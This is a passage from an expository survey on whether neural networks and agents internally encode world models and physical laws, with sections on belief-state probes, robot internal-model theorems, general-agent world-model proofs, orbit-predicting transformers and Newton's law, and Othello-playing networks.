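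The models' actual predictions were less impressive. One of the better models was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that used only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues had also selected sources that the models could predict well. They suggest that the models' activity contains better information about the source than their output does, which would be another case of a system storing more than it uses.

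Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to compare a network's with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea nudged its activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each word or word fragment, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. A probe of a small transformer trained on this text recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was still 0.41 for a network whose training text jumped between the eight directions in no particular order. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the network recognising the eight directions, which doesn't require knowing how one follows another.

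Jerpelea's other result bears more directly on laws. The ring is the law of this hidden state, because it determines which direction can follow which. Jerpelea averaged the network's activity for each of the eight directions and looked for a ring among the averages, using only the text before the first change to make sure that the network wasn't just remembering the previous direction. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best, but it did not stand out in the network trained on random jumps. The ring accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, so there were other patterns too. Still, it is a trace of the rule by which the state changes, as well as of the state itself.

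Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text, with no planted state to look for. Of 13 candidate patterns, five predicted the next word better as a whole than any one of their parts did. Only one of the five also had some support from interventions, and it seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The case for belief states is strong for small networks with known sources but still weak for language models reading ordinary prose.

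### What a robot can find out by moving

A transformer in these experiments only observes, whereas a robot can also act and see what happens. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) ask whether a robot could come to mirror its environment using only its own commands and sensor readings.

Suppose a robot is in the leftmost of four rooms in a row. It can move left or right, but it stays where it is if it tries to move through an end wall. The leftmost room has a green lamp and the others are dark. The robot can begin by sorting its possible histories (sequences of commands) by whether they end in the green room or a dark one.

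Weinstein and colleagues call a grouping *sufficient* if adding the same command to any two histories in the same group always produces two histories that also share a group. The grouping by colour isn't sufficient, because "right" and "right, right" both end in darkness, but adding "left" leads back to the lamp only in the first case. The robot therefore has to split the dark group. It then has to separate "right, right" from "right, right, right" too, because adding "left" takes them into the two groups it has just separated. No more splits are necessary after that. The robot has sorted infinitely many histories into four groups, and commands lead from group to group exactly as they lead from room to room.

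Weinstein and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the robot splits its groups no more than sufficiency requires, the groups have the same structure that someone with a full view of the environment would get by sorting its states in the same way. This holds because each history ends in one definite state of the environment. Two histories that end in the same state will always be followed by the same readings, so the robot never has to separate them. If two states ever lead to different readings, so will the histories that end in them.

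The result matches the environment only if sensors and actions can reveal every difference between its states. Suppose the four rooms form a circle, with green lamps in two opposite rooms. The robot ends up with two groups, one green and one dark, and each move takes it from one to the other. It would get the same two groups in a circle of six rooms with a green lamp in every other room. However far it walked, the robot couldn't learn how many rooms there are, or what colour the walls are if it can't see them.

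However, a robot may need very little sensing. Weinstein and colleagues describe an arm with three joints that each turn one degree at a time. The arm feels a click in exactly one position and senses nothing elsewhere. With no obstacles, the arm has 360³ positions, or about 46.7 million. In principle, predicting when the click will come is enough to distinguish all of them.

The proof makes strong assumptions: nothing in the environment is random, the sensors are free of noise, the robot can get from any state to any other, and it considers every possible sequence of commands. The result for the arm also requires that no command move the arm from two different positions to the same one. A robot couldn't simply run the procedure, because there are infinitely many histories to sort. Weinstein and colleagues admit that their assumption of sufficiency is unrealistic and that the match it produces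 is closer than most applications need.

The match depends on the robot keeping few internal states as well as predicting correctly. If it entered a new state for every history, no state would ever be followed by two different readings, but the states would look nothing like the four rooms. They take on the structure of the rooms only when the robot merges as many histories as it can while still predicting correctly. Similarly, the summaries in Wentworth's regulator matched probability distributions only when its memory was minimal.

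Even then, a system can mirror its environment without storing a compact law. With six possible commands in each position, a complete table of the arm's movements would have about 280 million entries. They all follow from the law that each command turns one joint by one degree unless something is in the way. The theorem guarantees the structure of the table but not this short description, so a robot could satisfy it with a very large version of the lookup table for falling stones.

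### Shrinking the world to what reaches the agent

The same reasoning applies to someone building a world for an agent. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers simulated environments for testing AI systems before their release. The designer has to reproduce only the *interface*, the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. No agent, however intelligent, can tell apart two worlds with the same interface.

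Suppose a simulated robot handles a deck of 52 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera shows only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ arrangements, which take 226 bits to distinguish. But two arrangements with the same order of colours give the same probabilities for what the camera will show, whatever the robot does. Merging them leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ arrangements, or 49 bits. This merging is called *bisimulation*, and it extends the idea of sufficiency to worlds that involve chance. After it, though, the designer can no longer check whether the queen of hearts was on top when the robot did something odd.

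Merging states that behave alike doesn't always produce the smallest model. For example, a box might contain two coins. An agent can set each coin to heads or tails, but can then look at only one of them, after which the box tosses both again. The four settings are HH, HT, TH and TT, and no two of them behave alike, so none can be merged. But we can get the forecast for TT by adding the forecasts for HT and TH and subtracting the forecast for HH. This gives a probability of heads of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the first coin and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. A model with three states can therefore reproduce everything the agent could observe, if it represents TT as HT plus TH minus HH.

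Rosas and colleagues show that models with negative weights of this kind can always be reduced to the smallest possible size, which ordinary models sometimes cannot reach. However, the designer can no longer interpret the model. Nothing can be in the state HH with a probability of −1, so nobody can run the simulation by choosing a state at each step, or inspect it to find out what has happened.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and an older type of network on sources whose most compact description goes beyond ordinary probabilities over hidden states. The networks' activity fitted the compact description better than it fitted an ordinary model with limited memory. A researcher looking inside a good predictor for a list of the world's possible states might therefore find a compressed model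 in which no part stands for any single state.

A designer who wants to know what an agent could learn can limit the search to models that contain only information from past actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states that give the same predictions reduces every such model, however large, to the same smallest one. Its states are causal states defined for an agent that acts. This smallest model can be bigger than a model with negative weights, but the agent could in principle track its state as events unfold. Two perfect predictors in the robot's position might start with different models of what lies behind the camera, one with 52 distinct cards and the other with only red and black ones. Once each had merged the states that gave the same predictions, both would have the same model, which would not include suits.

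## What an agent with many goals must encode

A perfect predictor must track whatever affects its forecasts, but an agent mainly has to choose what to do, and perhaps it could choose well without being able to forecast anything. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because "the world is its own best model". A robot that keeps checking its surroundings and reacting to them has little use for an internal copy of them that may be out of date.

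A *model-based* agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to plan. A *model-free* agent learns which actions to take without being built to predict their effects, and some model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks. Researchers have found signs that such agents develop models anyway. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether these agents could avoid developing a model. They prove that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, its choices reveal how its environment responds to actions.

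### Goals with steps and alternatives

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the *transition probability* P is the fixed chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error. Such a model describes how states change, but not which state the world is in now.

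The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next time step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. It needs to do only one, so it should choose the one more likely to work.

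An agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would reach a goal 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose a ferry with an autopilot is trying to cross a sandbar, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. After each attempt, the ferry can return and try again. We want to find this probability by questioning the autopilot, without watching a single crossing. So we give it a goal with two alternatives:

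- hoist a red flag now, then make ten attempts, of which at most k succeed;
- hoist a blue flag now, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

The autopilot has to pick a flag before it makes any attempts. If k is 2, the red alternative has a 38% chance of success and the blue one 62%, so a perfect autopilot hoists blue. If k is 3, red has a 65% chance, so it hoists red. As we raise k from 0, the choice therefore switches from blue to red at 3, and we estimate the probability as 3/10. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.355 would have produced the same switch. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 30, which narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

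An imperfect autopilot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the worse flag as long as that flag's chance is at least half the other's. It could then switch only at 2, 3 or 4, so our estimate would be somewhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete table of transition probabilities. The procedure uses only the agent's first action.

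The early commitment matters for Brooks's argument because once the autopilot has hoisted a flag, it can no longer use what it observes to choose a better one. If it could make a few trial crossings first, it could choose well without knowing the probability in advance. The proof therefore applies to agents that are already competent when they receive a goal, but not to agents that become competent through trial and error.

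### How accurate the recovered model is

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the bar and trying to cross it and one for the result, and the flag adds another. N attempts therefore need a depth of n = 2N + 1. The average number of successes is NP, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). A standard inequality due to Chebyshev limits how far the switch can be from this average, to at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations. Dividing by N and substituting (n − 1)/2 for N gives the error limit in Theorem 1, where P̂ is the estimate:

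|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error limit is 0.1 for a depth of 51 and 0.01 for a depth of 5,001, so ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times the depth. With δ = 0.5 and a depth of 51, the limit is about 0.14. Even a very unreliable agent reveals a lot about P if its goals are deep enough. An agent that achieves goals of depth 5,001 at only 1% of the best possible rate reveals P to within 0.1.

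The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, it guarantees that an estimate derived from a perfect agent at depth 51 is accurate only to within about 0.006, which is six times P. The agent could be very good at all goals of that depth and know almost nothing about a reef that sinks one ferry in a thousand.

### An experiment with agents that plan

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using simpler goals that made the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the ferry, for example, one success (0.3) is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). Anyone who saw a perfect autopilot make those two choices could infer that the probability of success lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

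The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth from 10 to 50 roughly halved the most experienced agents' error, from 0.066 to 0.034, but a depth of 600 reduced it only to 0.031. Presumably most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

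At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still worked because they did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved that good average performance on the test goals is enough. Part of the error limit then depends only on the average failure rate, not on the depth of the goals.

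The limitation of the experiment that matters more for Brooks's claim is that all the agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The results therefore show that the method can recover a model an agent already has from its choices alone, but not that a model-free agent would develop one.

### Goals that end after one step

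Theorem 2 concerns agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

Suppose the ferry has three routes and its only goal is to be across the bar at the next step. If all three routes are equally likely to work, any choice is optimal, whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%. An observer who sees the autopilot take the middle route can't rule out such a tie, and so learns nothing definite about the probability. If the routes differ, the autopilot has to know which is best, but not how likely any of them is to work.

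The flags avoid this problem because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes for the same action. This is also how Theorem 1 improves on the good regulator theorem, which a constant response can satisfy. Theorem 1 is still compatible with Brooks's robots if they only need to react suitably to whatever is in front of them.

### One reward instead of many goals

Researchers often train an agent to maximise a single reward rather than to achieve many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for one reward reveals about the environment. Their agent sees the current state, always takes the same action in the same state, and receives a reward that depends on the state.

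If an observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies, so the observer gains 20 bits.

The proof divides the space of possible environments into equal parts, one for each policy. Suppose two policies differ only at one fork, where the first turns left and the second turns right. In any environment where the first policy is optimal, swapping the consequences of turning left and right at that fork makes the second policy optimal instead. This swap pairs up the environments without stretching or shrinking the space, so the two policies are optimal in equal volumes of the space. The same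 reasoning works for policies that differ in many states.

The parts must also not overlap. Two policies can tie for best only if the transition probabilities satisfy an exact equation, and the environments that satisfy it take up no volume, just as a curve drawn on a square takes up no area. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one of 4¹⁰ equal parts, which provides 20 bits of information.

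The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time. But 20 bits is a small part of a world model. This environment has 360 independent transition probabilities, and recording each on a 16-level scale would take 1,440 bits.

Those 20 bits needn't correspond to anything we would call knowledge, either. Suppose the best policy is to press the same button in every state. An observer who learns this gains 20 bits, because it identifies the best choice in all ten states. But a machine with only one working button could carry out that policy. The observer's information comes from combining the policy with the fact that it is optimal, and the machine doesn't have to contain that fact.

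### When conditions change

An agent may also have to cope with changes to the environment itself. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what affects what. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed environment.

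Suppose each state of a harbour includes the air pressure and the reading on a barometer. The transition probabilities give the probability of each combination of pressure and reading at the next step. An agent can plan perfectly with these numbers without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. But if someone jams the needle at "fair", an agent that believes the needle moves the pressure will expect good weather.

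Nayebi proves that even a perfect table of transition probabilities doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, two routes across the bar might each be open half the time. They could be open on the same days, or each could be open exactly when the other is closed. The table is the same in both cases, but when the agent fails to cross by one route, the other would also have failed in the first case and would have succeeded in the second.

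### Chance, hidden states and uneven skill

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent can act at random, its failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise the autopilot could choose its flag by tossing a coin and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choice would give no information about the sandbar. Below one half, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

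More surprisingly, the result holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an autopilot that can't see where it is could wander at random until it had made enough attempts. It would need to know the odds only when it chose a flag, and it might achieve the goal without ever knowing it had. Cifuentes acknowledges this is odd. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

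Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent falls short on some goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would still count as competent. The policy alone is then not enough to determine which model is right. But it may still be possible to get accurate estimates from the policy for transitions that the agent handles almost perfectly, such as those at a bottleneck.

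Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly limited conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that a robot that carries out instructions such as picking up a block must have a *partial* world model, which covers the situations and actions relevant to those instructions. A robot that is good at picking up blocks has to encode what happens when it grasps one, but perhaps not when it knocks one off the table.

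These theorems are also hard to use in practice to find out what an agent knows. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent, and working out how well the best one would do generally requires the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues could measure the failure rate because they had generated the environment. Someone studying an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to assume that it was competent or find other evidence that it was.

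### From a policy to a model inside the agent

Richens and colleagues describe learning a good enough policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. Someone who has the policy can calculate the model from it. The word "contain" in their title suggests something stronger, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show what the agent knows or whether it uses a model to plan.

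A policy in this sense covers every goal anyone might give the agent, but the agent deals with one goal at a time. For each ferry goal, it only has to choose between red and blue. An observer can work out the probability of a crossing by comparing the agent's choices for many values of k, but the agent may never make that comparison.

An agent could look up its choice of flag in a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For goals of depth 51, which allow 25 attempts, each combination needs 25 entries, one for each value of k from 0 to 24, so the table has 50,000 entries, each "red" or "blue". The agent also needs at most 400 more entries for directions from any state to any other. The proof of Theorem 1 requires competence only at goals like these, so it applies to this agent.

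If a system must exploit the match between its parts and the world to have a world model, the table does not contain one. Each row of 25 entries changes from blue to red at a point that depends on the probability, so the whole row could be said to stand for that probability, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for the temperature. But the agent never uses the whole row, because it looks up only one entry for each goal. If the sandbar shifted and crossings became easier, someone would have to correct the affected entries one by one, as with the sealed box that stored a separate distance for every time.

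No table could cover every goal in the definition of a general agent. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even with two states, two actions and a depth of 2, there are more than 10⁷⁷ ways of writing a goal, although many are equivalent. An agent that can handle any of these goals must work out its choices from something much smaller than a table. Estimates of the transition probabilities and a planning method would be enough.

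That is a good reason to expect a general agent to contain a model, but the inference depends on the agent's limited memory as well as its success.

A result by Nayebi bears more directly on what is inside an agent. Suppose fog hides a sandbar, and an autopilot has to bet on whether the north channel is open. The chance is 90% if it saw a buoy to the north before the fog came down, and 10% if it saw the buoy to the south. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to make the same bet. When the cases are equally common, it will then be right half the time, although it could have been right 90% of the time. So to keep its failure rate low, the autopilot must distinguish the two cases in memory. But Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The autopilot in this example also only has to remember a fact about one channel, not a rule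 about how channels move.

The method can also miss a model that an agent has. The agent might have accurate estimates of the transition probabilities but plan so badly that it fails most of its goals. Richens and colleagues point out that probing its internal activity might then reveal the model when questions about its choices would not.

Even an agent with accurate estimates of every transition probability may not have a law. Theorem 1 would recover the same table of the three-jointed arm's movements from an agent that had the short rule behind them and from one that had only the entries. If the motors changed so that each command turned a joint by two degrees instead of one, the first agent could adapt by correcting one number, while the second would have to correct almost the whole table.

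## Whether a network that predicts orbits knows the law of gravity

An agent can have a full table of what its actions do without having the short rule behind the table. The same is true of a system that only makes forecasts, and planetary orbits are a good place to test it. Johannes Kepler could work out where Mars would be from the geometry of ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. Newton's law says that the pull between a sun and a planet is

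F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that predicts orbits might have found this law, or it might have found something more like Kepler's ellipses, or neither.

### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict which bin a planet would be in next. The training data came to about 20 billion tokens, the items that a transformer reads. On new solar systems, the transformer's predicted positions matched the true ones with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped moving.

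They then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further on a new task) to output the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They gave its answers for five random samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, and the program returned five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it did not depend on the distance to the sun.

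For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built an *oracle*, a simple predictor that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and copies its answer from the two most similar examples. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers in all five samples, so the formula search works when the answers are good. The comparison slightly favors the oracle, which didn't have to work out the masses or velocities from a list of positions.

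The force on a planet in newtons can't be calculated from its path alone, because the path hardly depends on the planet's own mass, for the same reason that a heavy stone and a light one fall together. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true values of the force from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, a network that knew the law could have calculated the other forces from the changing distance.

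The five formulas come from five samples of one fine-tuned network, which had one way of turning orbits into forces. A formula that fits one sample and fails on the next doesn't describe what the network is doing. Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves *as if* it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are better evidence that the network lacked Newton's law than that it contained five other laws.

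### Testing what a network assumes

Testing whether a network can predict forces checks one consequence of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also wanted a test that would work for any proposed model of the world, and based it on *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern a learner tends to assume when it generalises from little data. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner has to favour some of them. If a network has learned that the world has certain states, it should favour rules that depend on those states.

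Their *inductive bias probe* is easiest to follow with a walker on a row of five squares. The walker starts on square 1, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". A network trains on long lists of moves until it can continue them legally, for instance without going left from square 1. Nobody tells it about squares. The test then has three stages:

1. Toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1, and label 100 lists of moves according to the square where each one ends.
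2. Fine-tune the network on those 100 lists, then ask it to label new ones.
3. Go back to the original network and repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

The lists "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. A network that bases its labels on squares will give them the same label every time, however the coins land. Vafa and colleagues call this *respecting* state. "Right, right" ends on square 3, so its label should match the others in only about half the repetitions, when the coins land the same way. This is *distinguishing* state. Both measures are necessary, because a network that labelled everything 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

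A transformer scored 0.48 for respecting the five squares and 0.68 for distinguishing them, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet the top prediction of both networks was always a legal move.

For orbits, the states are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from them. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. It did no better when Vafa and colleagues retrained it on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body noticeably moves the other.

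The inductive bias probe tests what the network does with a new task, whereas an ordinary probe examines the network's activity. The form in which the network stores a state therefore doesn't matter, as long as it treats equal states the same way. An ordinary probe may find several possible descriptions of the state in the same activity without showing which one the network uses.

A low score, however, has more than one possible cause. The network may lack the states, or it may have them in a form that a little fine-tuning doesn't make usable. It may also have organised the same facts differently, for example as an ellipse, a place on it and the mass of the sun, which together determine a planet's position and velocity. Such a network could generalise smoothly from one ellipse to similar ellipses and still do badly on a test built around positions and velocities.

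### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues at Stanford traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network, beginning with the bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so at first bin 3,000 is no more like bin 3,001 than like bin 6,000. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned a map of space. The best linear readout predicted a bin's position with an R² of about 0.86, and in these readings a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Newton's law requires the distance to the sun, and a network with such a poor map can hardly calculate that distance.

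To find out what a good map requires, they trained small networks on a point that moves back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the shortfall from a perfect map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Using ten times as much data reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 14, while using a tenth as many bins reduces it by a factor of about 21. The formula comes from small networks, and the benefit of extra data tailed off in larger ones. But cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 still improved the map greatly.

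A simpler remedy is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network forecasting many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as input, so small errors build up, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Bins hide some of this error by rounding every prediction to a permitted value. When Liu and colleagues added random errors to the positions during training, the network became less sensitive to errors in its own predictions. It then predicted better from coordinates than from bins, whatever the amount of data.

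Even so, the network did not represent force precisely until they also restricted how much of the past it could see.

### Two positions or a hundred

We can use Newton's law to calculate a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet circles a sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the pull 1/r², and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. Its last two recorded positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). With no force, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it inwards by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. At a distance of 2, the shift would be a quarter as large.

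Liu and colleagues trained one network that had access to only the last two positions and another that had access to 100. A linear probe could read the force from the two-position network's activity with an R² of about 0.999, but from the 100-position network's activity with an R² of only about 0.9. Probes read the measurements of the ellipse, including its length, width and orientation, better from the 100-position network, with an R² of about 0.998 compared with about 0.9 for the two-position network.

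The network with the ellipse predicted better over long horizons. A method that relies on two positions is sensitive to errors in either of them. Even for a planet moving in a straight line, an error of 0.001 in the earlier position grows to 0.05 after 50 steps. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out many such errors. So training a network to predict as well as possible can lead it away from the law of gravity, even when it can represent the force.

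The rule that every planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus counts as a law on the definition used here, because it is compact and covers every orbit in the data. It covers less than Newton's law of gravity, since it doesn't describe how a stone falls and fails for a planet pulled by two suns.

A collision that knocked a planet onto a new orbit would show the difference. The two-position network should predict correctly again once it has seen two positions after the collision, whereas the other network would be fitting a single ellipse to positions from both the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model will work in situations far outside its training data.

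Their force-based network did not learn all of Newton's law, however. In their simulations the sun always had the same strength, so the force depended only on distance, not on mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving, but it takes a third to show how sharply its path is bending. A network with a context of two positions therefore could not have predicted those orbits accurately, even if it had learned the full law of gravity.

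### A board that the network never saw

Experiments on the board game Othello examine further whether a network uses what a probe finds. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs, which may have changed many times.

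In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without the rules or any picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising the games doesn't explain this, because a network trained without any game that opened with C5 still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

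Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, could recover the board from the network's activity with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, which suggests that the probes weren't simply computing the board on their own.

Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty never got below a 20% error rate. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The network labels discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine that label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of them.

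Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square. If the network used its internal board, its predictions should then fit the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors, judged against the new board, from 2.7 to 0.12. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity.

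The impossible boards matter because a board is only a state of the game, whereas the law of Othello determines which moves a given board allows and which discs they turn over. A network that picks the legal moves for a board that could not have appeared in its training data is applying the first part of that law well beyond that data.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. The usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is therefore incomplete, since it holds that the network first updates its board and then uses the board to find the legal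 moves. Late in the game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough.

### Enough of the board to move

Vafa and colleagues applied their test to Othello, with less favorable results. A transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they fine-tuned another type of network to draw the board, it often drew it incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

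The transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same moves. Its score for distinguishing such boards was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. It seems to recover enough of the board to list the legal moves, but to recover the rest less accurately.

Grouping boards by the moves they allow now is too coarse to give the causal states, since two boards in the same group may allow different moves later. But a transformer has access to the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction, so it can compute only what it needs for the next move and start again for the one after.

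These results are compatible with the earlier ones. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to identify which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never trained on games. Training on games had evidently taught the transformer something about the board that it could use in a new task, even if the test with 100 arbitrary labels didn't reveal this.

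### What the three kinds of test can show

A probe can detect only what the experimenter thought to look for. If Liu and colleagues had probed their long-context network only for force, they would have found an R² of 0.9 and might have concluded that the network had nearly discovered Newton's law, when it represented the shape of the orbit much better. Force and the shape of an orbit are related, so a network that tracks one will usually carry some information about the other.

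The case for a force-based network rests on linear probes, which don't show that the network's forecasts depend on the force the probes detect. Restricting the network to two positions makes this dependence more likely, because the network then has few other ways to predict so well.

An intervention such as Li and colleagues' altered discs does show that the network uses its board, at least for the output the experimenter watches. The reasoning is the same as in the Evans-Davies test, where resetting one part changes a whole family of answers. But getting the right moves after altering the discs doesn't show whether the network could use its board for anything other than choosing moves.

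The experimenter has to set a new task for that. Success on the task is strong evidence that the network has learned something general, and this test is the closest of these to what we ask of a student who claims to understand gravity. Failure is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues' test showed that their network couldn't transfer what it had learned to forces, but only a probe of the bins suggested why. A network that fails may still have stored something relevant, since language models often hold facts that the usual questions don't elicit.

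On this evidence, the original orbit network did not know the law of gravity. The two-position network probably represents the force around one particular sun, though nobody has shown that it can use this representation for anything except predicting orbits. The Othello network knows a lot about which moves are legal in a given position, but this knowledge may be piecemeal.

### Fractured understanding

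The philosopher Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that we should expect piecemeal knowledge. Freeborn counts a system as understanding a property of a target if it contains a model that tracks real regularities, rather than just memorising examples, and can use that model to make predictions. Stable links must also connect the model to the target, such as the rule that turns a planet's position into a number the network can read. Such understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks many networks have some.

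According to his *fractured understanding hypothesis*, it typically falls short of scientific understanding in five ways:

- The network's internal variables don't match the natural ones, as when Othello discs turn out to be "mine" and "yours".
- It relies on many locally effective rules, not a few general principles.
- Its competence can change abruptly when a small change in the input takes it from one of these rules to another.
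- It may depend on patterns that hold only in its training data.
- It mixes separate factors together, so that it can't easily reuse one without the others.

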